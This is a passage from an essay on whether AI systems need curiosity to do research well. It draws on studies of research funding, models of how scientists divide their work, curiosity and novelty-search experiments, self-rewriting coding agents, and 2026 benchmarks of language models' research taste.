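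The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research, commissioned a study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Its 1968 report covered five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. It traced them to about 340 events and classified about 70% of these as research with no practical mission.

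Each agency had paid for a study that supported its own way of funding research. But both conclusions could be true, because the studies covered different periods. Hindsight counted only work done since the Second World War, while TRACES went back 50 years or more.

For a missile designed in 1960, the Hindsight teams would have looked back no further than 1945. They found that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, so it would usually fall within that 15-year window. Some undirected research took 20 years or more, so it would have had to begin by 1940, before the window opened. In TRACES, research without a mission was most common between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, a peak that a study with a 15-year window would have missed.

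The choice of inventions mattered too. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* compared new weapons with ones that did the same job 10 to 20 years earlier, so it didn't count any science that both relied on, such as Newton's laws. The TRACES researchers chose some inventions that had no real predecessor. The window may also matter less for routine upgrades, since the Hindsight events became rarer towards the start of the window.

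The Hindsight report warns readers not to conclude that basic science is useless. It points out that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier but knew no wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor.

An AI with a practical goal would therefore be wrong to fund research the way the Defense Department funded upgrades. It would need some research that might take 30 years to become useful, and it would have a reason to wait if its goal extended far into the future. TRACES started with successes and did not count the undirected projects that led nowhere, so we can't use its figures to estimate how likely such a project is to succeed or how much of this research would be worth doing.

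Neither study recorded the scientists' motives. "Undirected" means that nobody had assigned the problem, and a scientist may choose her own problem out of curiosity or in the hope of becoming famous.

Some of the useful science in Project Hindsight came from people who disagreed with their colleagues. In the cases the project's staff examined, other scientists knew about the approach that eventually worked, but many doubted it. Each time, the person who succeeded left the group and found money elsewhere. A field may therefore do better if its members do not all pursue the idea that looks best.

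### Dividing the work

The philosopher Philip Kitcher modeled this problem mathematically in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In his main example, chemists can try to find the structure of an important molecule by studying it with X-rays or by building models. One method looks more promising, but if everyone uses it and it fails, nobody will find the answer.

Here is a small version with ten chemists. Suppose method A has a 60% chance of being workable and method B a 30% chance, and they can't both be. If *n* chemists use a workable method, the chance that one of them finds the structure is *n*/(*n* + 1). One chemist would have a 1 in 2 chance, two would have a 2 in 3 chance, and so on. If *a* chemists use A and *b* use B, the chance that someone finds the structure is

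0.6 × *a*/(*a* + 1) + 0.3 × *b*/(*b* + 1).

Whoever finds it wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. An individual's chance of winning is then 0.6/(*a* + 1) with method A and 0.3/(*b* + 1) with method B.

| Chemists using A and B | Chance that someone finds the structure | Each A user's chance of the prize | Each B user's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
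| 10 and 0 | 54.5% | 5.5% | – |
| 7 and 3 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 6 and 4 | 75.4% | 8.6% | 6.0% |

If each chemist cares only about using the method most likely to be right, all ten will choose A. But if they want the prize, the first to switch to B will raise her chance of winning from 5.5% to 15%. Others will follow until seven use A and three use B, when nobody can do better by switching. Their selfishness has raised the chance of a discovery from 54.5% to 75%, close to the maximum.

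In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens used a similar model to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Once one team has found the structure of a molecule, the world gains little when another team finds it again. If two methods might both lead to a discovery, some of the effort put into the weaker one will be wasted, because the stronger one would have succeeded anyway. The best division of scientists therefore puts more of them on the stronger method than it would if the second discovery were also valuable. The priority rule pushes scientists in the same direction, because those using the weaker method are more likely to come second and so get little credit.

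These models show that a scientific community can do well even if its members mainly want credit, but not that loving truth is bad for science. The truth-seekers in the example do badly because each ignores what the others are doing. If they wanted someone to find the structure, no matter who, they could agree that six of them would use A and four would use B.

A paperclip maximizer that needed the structure could do the same with ten copies of itself. It would not have to offer them a prize, and it would be slightly more likely to succeed than the credit-seekers.

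This works only if the AI has a reasonable estimate of each method's chances. Suppose it wrongly believes that B has only a 1% chance of being workable. Moving one copy from A to B would then seem to very slightly reduce the chance of success, so the AI would put all ten on A, and its real chance would be 54.5%. Ten human chemists would probably disagree about B, and one of them might believe in it enough to try it. The AI could imitate this by giving its copies different estimates, or by always keeping a few on methods it considers hopeless. But someone has to think of method B before anyone can try it, and in both models the list of methods is given.

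## Experiments with curious and novelty-seeking programs

Most experiments with exploring programs use games or mazes, so they are only a rough model of research. But they help explain when heading straight for a goal fails and what can be done about it.

### When the best reward is not the goal

Designers usually reward a program for exactly what they want it to achieve. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treated the designer's aim and the program's reward as separate things. They defined the optimal reward as the one that leads the program to do best by the designer's measure. In symbols, it is the reward *r* that maximizes

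E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is everything that happens to the program over its life if it learns from *r*, *F*(*h*) is how well that life meets the designer's aim, and E is the average over the environments the program might face. Since the designer's aim is itself one of the possible rewards, the optimal reward can't do worse than it, but it may do better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lived on a grid of nine squares that formed three dead-end corridors. There was a worm at the end of one corridor, which the bird could not see until it reached the same square. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's aim was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried rewards of the form

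reward = *a* × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last did the same thing in the same situation. The second part is zero for something the bird did one step ago and close to 1 for something it hasn't done for a long time.

| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
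| Best mixture found (*a* = 0.147, *b* = 0.989) | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than the one that moved at random. It planned as if only what it could currently observe mattered, so it kept expecting worms where it had found one before, and got stuck. The best reward weighted exploring almost seven times as heavily as eating, which kept the bird going round the corridors.

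The first bird starved because it could not keep track of which corridors it had already checked, though a critic of fixed-goal AI might blame the fact that it cared only about food. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested a bird that could keep track, in longer runs of the same task. It needed no reward for exploring and ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps, while the curious bird with the poor memory ate about 75.

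Sorg and colleagues also tested birds that could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Getting food sometimes required planning eight steps ahead. Birds that could plan that far gained nothing from a reward for exploring. Birds that could plan only part of the way gained a lot, in some cases as much as from planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the fewer limits an agent has, the less it gains from a reward that differs from the designer's aim.

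Every agent that does science has severe limits, so the conjecture does not imply that a real AI could do research well without a reward for exploring. However, a paperclip maximizer that knew its own limits could take the designer's role. If it needed probes to look for iron on distant planets, it could build them with a reward for visiting new places without changing its own final goal.

### Novelty search

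In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) removed the goal from the search. Their method, novelty search, evolves neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. In their main experiment, each network steered a simulated robot through a maze.

1. Start with 250 simple networks. Run each one in the maze and record where its robot ends up.
2. Score each network by how far its robot's end point is from the nearest end points of other robots, including those in an archive of earlier discoveries.
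3. Add a network to the archive if its score is high enough.
4. Breed new networks from the highest scorers, with small random changes such as an extra connection, and test those in the same way.
5. Stop when a robot reaches the exit.

The score in the second step is

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*),

where *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are the *k* nearest end points and dist measures how far apart two end points are. For example, suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and *k* is 2. Using ordinary distance, a robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that gets to 10 metres scores 7.5. Once many robots have crashed into the nearest wall, a network can score well only by getting its robot somewhere else, and before long that takes some skill at steering.

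Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a version that scored networks by how close their robots finished to the exit, and with one that scored them at random. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit. The open maze was the same maze with two walls removed, so robots could wander outside.

| Score based on | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Open maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
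| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the result for closeness in the hard maze as 4 of 40, which makes no real difference.) Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its robots travelled 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots bred to go as far as possible. A robot can get a little further by toppling forwards, but learning to topple well does not lead to walking.

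Lehman and Stanley draw a much broader conclusion, that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them". They compare an ambitious goal to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips your fingers more tightly when you pull. To get out, you must first push your fingers further in. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less we can learn from measuring how close we are to it. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to human achievement and say that people can explore intelligently without an objective.

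Novelty search, though, abandons only a way of measuring progress. The robots bred for closeness did badly because a short distance to the exit was a poor sign that they were on the right path. Someone desperate to get out of a maze will still walk away from the exit if the path goes that way. An agent that wants to reach the exit can also use novelty search, and Lehman and Stanley did roughly that. They checked whether each robot had reached the exit, and without this check they would not have known that the search had found a solution.

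The researchers' aim also influenced what counted as new. They wanted a robot that could reach a particular place, so they compared robots by where they stopped rather than, say, how often they turned. When they compared robots only by distance from the exit, two robots on opposite sides of it could look the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

The open-maze result is the most worrying one for anyone who wants to do science by seeking novelty. Outside the walls, the robots could always find another new spot to stop at, and reaching it taught them nothing about mazes. Science has the same problem, since there will always be another beach where nobody has counted the pebbles. Novelty helps only if something restricts the search to the kinds of novelty that are likely to be useful, as the walls did in the enclosed maze.

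Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better than pursuing an objective. They report that when another researcher repeated the maze experiment, searches that rewarded novelty alone found solutions fastest, but searches that rewarded both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones.

### Rewards for being surprised

Another approach is to reward a program when it fails to predict what happens next. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to 1991 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and credits *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) with reviving it. The reward is surprisal, which is higher when the program assigned a lower probability to what it observed next. In practice, programs usually predict a simplified version of the image instead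 of every pixel.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave programs only this reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. They used the game scores only to measure the programs' performance. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the program improved because a broken wall is harder to predict than a complete one. It avoided losing because losing would bring back the complete wall, which it had seen many times. Two curious programs playing Pong against each other learned to keep the ball going for so long that the game software broke down.

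Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games partly because designers build games to lead players from one new thing to the next. Nature was not designed to lead physicists this way. There were exceptions even among the games, such as Ice Hockey, where a curious program could do worse than random play.

They also tested adding curiosity to a goal. A program rewarded only for reaching the last of nine rooms in a simulated maze never got there, so it had nothing to learn from. A program that also received a small reward for surprise typically learned to reach the room every time.

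Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and let the program switch it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically. The program could never predict the next channel, so it kept collecting rewards for switching, like a program that maximizes surprisal by tossing coins.

Schmidhuber's own solution, also from 1991, was to reward a program for getting better at predicting. If its error in predicting a tune falls from 3 bits to 1, it gets a reward of 2. Its error in predicting a fair coin stays at 1 bit however long it trains, so it gets no reward for continuing. Another solution is to have the program predict the result of a fixed calculation on the current picture. The calculation involves no chance, so the program's error is large mainly for kinds of picture it has rarely seen.

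It is less clear how much these rewards help in general. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, kept the learning method the same and changed only the reward for exploring. They found no significant improvement in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are very hard to earn, or in other games chosen for being hard to explore. In easier games, some of the rewards did worse than having the program act at random a small fraction of the time. Some of the earlier successes may therefore have come from other differences between the programs.

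### Exploring without a reward for it

*Go-Explore* (2019) proposes that programs with curiosity rewards do badly in games like Montezuma's Revenge for two reasons. They lose track of promising places they have visited, and their own exploratory moves throw them off course when they try to return. The Go-Explore method deals with both problems. *First return, then explore* (2020), by Ecoffet, Huizinga, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, describes an improved version.

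The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by loading a saved game, and then presses buttons at random, adding any new situation to the archive. If it reaches an archived situation with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the stored route with the new one. A second stage of training then uses the best routes to produce a player that can cope with random disturbances and does not need saved games.

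In Montezuma's Revenge, this player averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best previous program and 4,753 for an average human. In Pitfall, where earlier programs had scored nothing under the same rules, it averaged 6,954, slightly more than an average human.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested programs on a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. A standard learning program found no reward in a billion frames of training. A program with an extra reward for reaching rarely visited situations also found none, even though it trained for 50 times as long as Go-Explore's exploration stage. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves.

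Go-Explore gets no reward for novelty. It explores because it is programmed to return to earlier points and try actions from there, and it uses the game's score to decide which routes to keep. In Soares's terms, it has some of the behaviour of curiosity without the drive. It is good evidence that a system with a fixed target can explore well without being rewarded for exploring.

Go-Explore's success in games is weaker evidence about science. People wrote its instructions for exploring, and it could return to an earlier point by reloading a saved game, whereas a chemist can't restore a laboratory after an explosion. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to find its own way back, but it was still exploring a game with a score.

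### Programs that rewrite themselves

Newer systems use similar ideas to improve AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes better versions of itself. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests it.

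The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read, edit and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reviews its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

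After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems used from SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were in the software around the language model, which itself did not change. They included better editing tools and a step that makes several attempts and chooses the best.

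To test whether the archive helped, Zhang and colleagues ran the system without it, so that each new agent came from the latest one that still worked. This version did worse on both tests, because one bad change made later improvements harder. But the comparison is not very demanding, since someone who cared only about the score would build on the best agent so far rather than the latest.

The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two agents that scored lower than their own parents. A system that built only on its top scorer would have missed this route, though it might have found another that was just as good.

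In another comparison, the original agent made every change to the later agents, so improvements in their coding could not lead to better changes. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The gains therefore depended both on keeping some unpromising agents and on letting agents get better at making changes.

The system scored its agents on fixed tests and could not change the tests or its own rule for choosing parents. It explored widely to get higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could change its tasks as it improves, so it would no longer be tied to a single objective.

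*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of several successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This partly answers Stanley and Lehman, because it uses the goal to look for good stepping stones instead of ignoring the goal. But it can judge a stepping stone only by what has already come of it, so the same method would not have helped anyone see the importance of Mendel's pea experiments in 1866.

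*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) presents a system whose agents share experience as they improve. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself, and this has improved its performance in more than one field. But improving how a system searches is different from choosing what counts as success.

Some other open-ended systems use a language model to predict which new tasks or behaviours people would find interesting, instead of maximizing a single score. These systems come closer to research, where no one can say in advance what a good result would look like, but the language model learned what people find interesting from human writing.

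### Does a learner need a curiosity drive?

People who expect a capable AI to act curious disagree about whether it would need a curiosity drive while learning. Some think any program that learns by trial and error in a complicated world needs a reward for exploring. They expect engineers to add one because it works, and think they might be able to remove it once the AI understands why investigating things is useful. Others think curiosity is a skill like any other, which training for a goal will produce if it helps achieve that goal.

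The results from the nine-room maze support the first view. A program can learn that exploring leads to reward only if it sometimes finds a reward by exploring, and the program without curiosity never did.

Singh and colleagues found something similar in an experiment about play. A program lived on a grid with two boxes. For the first 10,000 steps the boxes were empty, and for the next 10,000 any closed box contained food, which escaped unless the program ate it as soon as the box opened. They tried 54,000 rewards. The best one favoured opening boxes as well as eating, so the program practised while the boxes were empty and was ready when the food arrived. Some other rewards made it open boxes so often that it did not stop to eat.

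Supporters of the second view can reply that each new program needed to play because it started with no information about where the boxes were or how to open them. If it had started with the memories of a program that had run for all 20,000 steps, it could have practised in order to get the food that came later. Animals can't copy their parents' brains in this way, but engineers can copy a program along with its memories. Engineers can also run thousands of copies, have each try something different, and pool the results, so that no single copy has to be curious.

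Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the results of games it played against itself. It had no separate reward for protecting its queen, yet it learned to do so because losing the queen usually loses the game. But its designers also made it try some moves at random during training. Like Go-Explore, it explored because of how they set up the search.

So a learner needs some source of exploration, but this does not have to be a reward. A reward for exploring is more likely than a search procedure to leave an AI wanting to explore for its own sake. Language models have another source in the vast record of human discoveries they start with. Much of that record exists because people were curious, but this shows at most that someone had to be curious first, and the AI may not need to be curious itself.

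Whether an AI could later do without a curiosity drive depends on what else it has learned. Go-Explore's finished player hardly needs to explore, because its game stays much the same. The bird had to explore all its life because the worm kept moving. Without a reward for exploring, the bird would have starved unless it also had a better memory. In a world of nine squares, memory and planning were enough to replace curiosity. Research may always involve looking further ahead than any agent can plan, so an AI scientist would probably still need a habit of exploring, even if it were no longer rewarded for it.

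## Tests of research taste in AI models

An AI scientist would have to tell promising questions and experiments from poor ones, which Polanyi thought people do by a sense of beauty. In 2026, several groups tested how well language models make these judgments. Together, the tests cover designing experiments and interpreting the results, choosing problems, and judging proposals written by others.

Tests of research taste can show whether learning from human writing and from rewards is enough to produce this skill, but they cannot show whether a model values knowledge for its own sake.

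### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, in areas such as choosing data to train a language model on and making a model resist prompts designed to trick it. Each problem came with a program that scored solutions, and the aim was to get the highest score.

Jaffe and Sherburn separated designing experiments from coding them, because a model with poor ideas can beat one with good ideas by programming better. The model under test only described experiments in words. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The first model then designed its next experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours had passed.

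For comparison, 24 human experts worked on the same problems with the same coding model and time limits. At least two experts tried each problem, and only the best human attempt counted. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

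The main measure was efficiency with computing time:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it.

If the expert took all 40 hours to reach their best score and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the multipliers across problems with a geometric mean, so a model that was twice as efficient as the expert on one problem and half as efficient on another would have an overall multiplier of √(2 × ½) = 1.

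The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems and a model's multiplier could differ greatly between them. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. But their final scores, which ignore how long the models took, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of faster growth. The recent surge is mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

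The models achieved their results without inventing new components. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined known components, and a few changed a component substantially, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this does not show that people are more inventive. Among the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% had a modified component. Forty hours on one processor may not be enough for anyone to invent much.

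Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than chance. If a program scores 71%, 73% and 72% when trained three times in the same way, a change that brings it to 73% may have done nothing. The strongest experts measured this random variation in their first experiments and ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. This is a real weakness in a scientist, but it has no obvious connection to goals, because a paperclip maximizer would also do worse if it mistook random variation for improvement.

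Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the results of experiments. This matters because a model can skip an experiment whose result it can predict. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked what score each experiment would get. The best models' accuracy is about halfway between that of guessing the previous score again and the limit that random variation places on any prediction.

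These tests all used problems with a clear score, which real research seldom has. So Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score, and they might also have been slower without it.

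In almost every run without a score, the two models made their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. This is a modest version of what Parker's climate scientists did when they turned a worry about deaths from heat into a question about hot nights.

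Even then, someone else had chosen the problem. The same is true of a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. They hope that giving AI well-specified problems will free people to work on the vaguer and riskier ones, which they think need human judgement most.

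### Choosing a question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) tested both question choice and study design. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to choose a question about cause and effect in American politics and propose a study to answer it. To show the models good taste, they provided summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher in the field and Hall's former adviser. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals.

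Graders then compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were PhD candidates who did not know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important, assuming for the second judgment that nobody knew the answers yet.

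On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder only 9% of the time, while almost all the leading models released since January 2026 came out ahead of him. Early models tended to propose comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, though such states usually differ in other ways. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance divides similar cases. For example, a researcher might compare districts where a party narrowly won with districts where it narrowly lost.

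The comparison is a little unfair to Snyder. Some of his papers are decades old, and the models could draw on methods others have developed since. He also had to carry out his studies with whatever data existed, while the models wrote proposals, which can look convincing until someone tries them.

The newest models still mostly lost to Snyder on the importance of the question, but the human graders did not consistently agree with one another about which questions were better. Graders can favour Snyder's questions overall even if no one can reliably say which particular ones are better. Suppose two graders each prefer his question in 65% of pairs, but for unrelated reasons. They will agree in about 55% of cases (0.65² + 0.35²), as often as if each were tossing a coin weighted towards Snyder.

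Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political question is a meaningful concept. They also suggest that we may value a question partly because a person asked it. The second idea does not easily explain these results, since the graders did not know who had asked each question, though they may sometimes have guessed.

The models may also have done poorly because they were asked for an important question but not told what it should be important for. A political scientist judges importance by her own interests and her sense of what colleagues care about, while a fixed-goal AI would judge it by its goal. If its goal were to raise voter turnout, it would need to identify the question that would do most to raise turnout, whether or not PhD candidates found that question exciting. A fairer test for our purposes would give the models such a goal.

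### Predicting what a field will do next

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, began by comparing models' research proposals with what researchers went on to do, rather than asking anyone's opinion of what was important. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and had six models search it and write more than 90,000 proposals in all. Then they checked how far these matched the papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

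A language model summarized each paper and proposal under five headings, including the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and judged which headings matched. Rarer matches counted for more. Each match was weighted by its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of 2026 papers that matched another 2026 paper on that heading. In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, 28% of the papers shared a problem with another paper but only 4% shared an approach, so a match on the problem had a weight of 1.8 and a match on the approach had a weight of 4.6.

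The human baseline was how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The models' proposals reached about 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the earlier papers they cited. Writing more proposals hardly helped, and a model's score levelled off far below the human baseline even when it wrote as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times the original number.

The baseline was low. By the weighted measure, other papers matched only about 12% of the content of a typical 2026 paper. Researchers seldom duplicate one another's work, and a person who proposed something nobody else was doing would also score badly.

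To find out whether the unmatched proposals were neglected opportunities or bad ideas, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| | Presentation | Contribution | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 62.5 | 54.0 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
| All proposals | 58.2 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 38.5 |
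| Proposals that matched a human paper | 58.7 | 45.5 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Proposals with no match | 57.6 | 45.1 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were the least likely to succeed, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions rather than overlooked ones. The evidence for this is weak. Matched and unmatched proposals got nearly the same overall rating. Reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written (they also suspected 39% of the human papers) and may have rated the proposals lower for that reason. Researchers also usually drop an idea that fails before writing a paper about it, so the human ideas had already been filtered, while nobody had tried the proposals.

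The models were also not the strongest available. They included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are built to be cheap and fast, but none of the leading models that did well in TasteVal or at designing political studies.

### Judging proposals

Choosing between existing proposals should be easier than thinking of a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

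At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores, and agreement rose to 68% among the judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs that allowed a more direct comparison between researchers, the figure was 83%.

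The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Most others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points either way.

Fable 5 did worse on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed, than on pairs that answered different questions. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs with different questions. Since it averaged 60% overall, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. When the researchers hid the question, models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. So part of the gap came from applying the wrong standard, and changing the instructions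 was enough to narrow it.

The recordings of the experts' discussions help explain why they had disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21% they weighted or combined importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

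That last group, about a fifth of the disputes, is the kind of disagreement Kuhn described. The misreadings, gaps in knowledge and differing expectations are mistakes or uncertainties about facts, which an AI with any goal would have reason to resolve.

### Training a model to have taste

Taste seems to be partly knowledge of what tends to work, so perhaps a model could learn it from examples. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, using citations as the training signal. Their method, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, has three stages.

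1. Pair up papers from the same field and about the same time, where one has many more citations than the other. Tong and colleagues made 720,341 such pairs from 2.1 million papers.
2. Train a judge. It reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons about them, and says which has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Train a proposer. It reads one paper and suggests several ideas for following it up. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

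In the second stage, the judge answers the same question several times, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that beat the average. If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A right answer then gets a weight of (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about +0.6, and a wrong one gets about −1.7. If all eight are right, none beats the average, so that pair contributes nothing to training.

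In the third stage, an idea's reward is the fraction of the proposer's other ideas that it beats, so nobody has to rate it on an absolute scale. If the proposer suggests four ideas and one of them beats two of the other three, that idea's reward is 2/3.

Training improved the judge's accuracy considerably, as the table shows for the larger of two recent versions. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25%.

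| What the judge had to predict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers of the same period as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 (after the training data ended) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first of these tests. The judge's accuracy also improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs with closely matched topics, so it did not succeed just by recognizing famous names or popular topics.

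These scores are much higher than the 60% on safety proposals, but the tasks are different. In these tests, one paper in each pair had many more citations than the other, and both abstracts described finished work. The safety proposals all came from a single model and described work that nobody had done.

It is less clear that the proposer acquired taste. Three other language models judged its ideas better than those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues trained a proposer with a judge that had never learned from citations, that proposer's ideas still won 73% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from practice at writing ideas that language models rate highly, and nobody tested any of the ideas by carrying them out.

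### Good judgement or conformity?

All of these tests except TasteVal measure how well a model agrees with people, using graders' opinions, later papers or citations. A model could do well by learning what scientists approve of, even when the scientists are wrong.

Expert opinion clearly has this weakness. A model that perfectly predicted the advice of Mario Capecchi's reviewers would have rejected his prizewinning project. Experts may also favour projects that are ready to start. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a proposal to study AI-driven news in a language with few speakers and no existing data with one to study it in English, where data and early results are available. A panel could reasonably call the English study more feasible. But if panels keep doing this, the first language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied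 before, and an AI trained on their decisions would learn to avoid it too.

Matching later publications is an even poorer sign of quality. In IdeaTaste, Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, yet reviewers rated its ideas lowest, at 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but got the highest rating of the six models, at 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers.

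The measure can count an idea as a miss even though it might work as well as the published one, as in one of Zhong and colleagues' own examples. Some language models consist of many parts, only a few of which are in use at any moment, and fetching the right parts from storage takes time. A 2026 paper dealt with this by training the model to reuse parts it had fetched recently. One AI proposal, which counted as a miss on approach, was instead to predict which parts the model was about to need and fetch them early.

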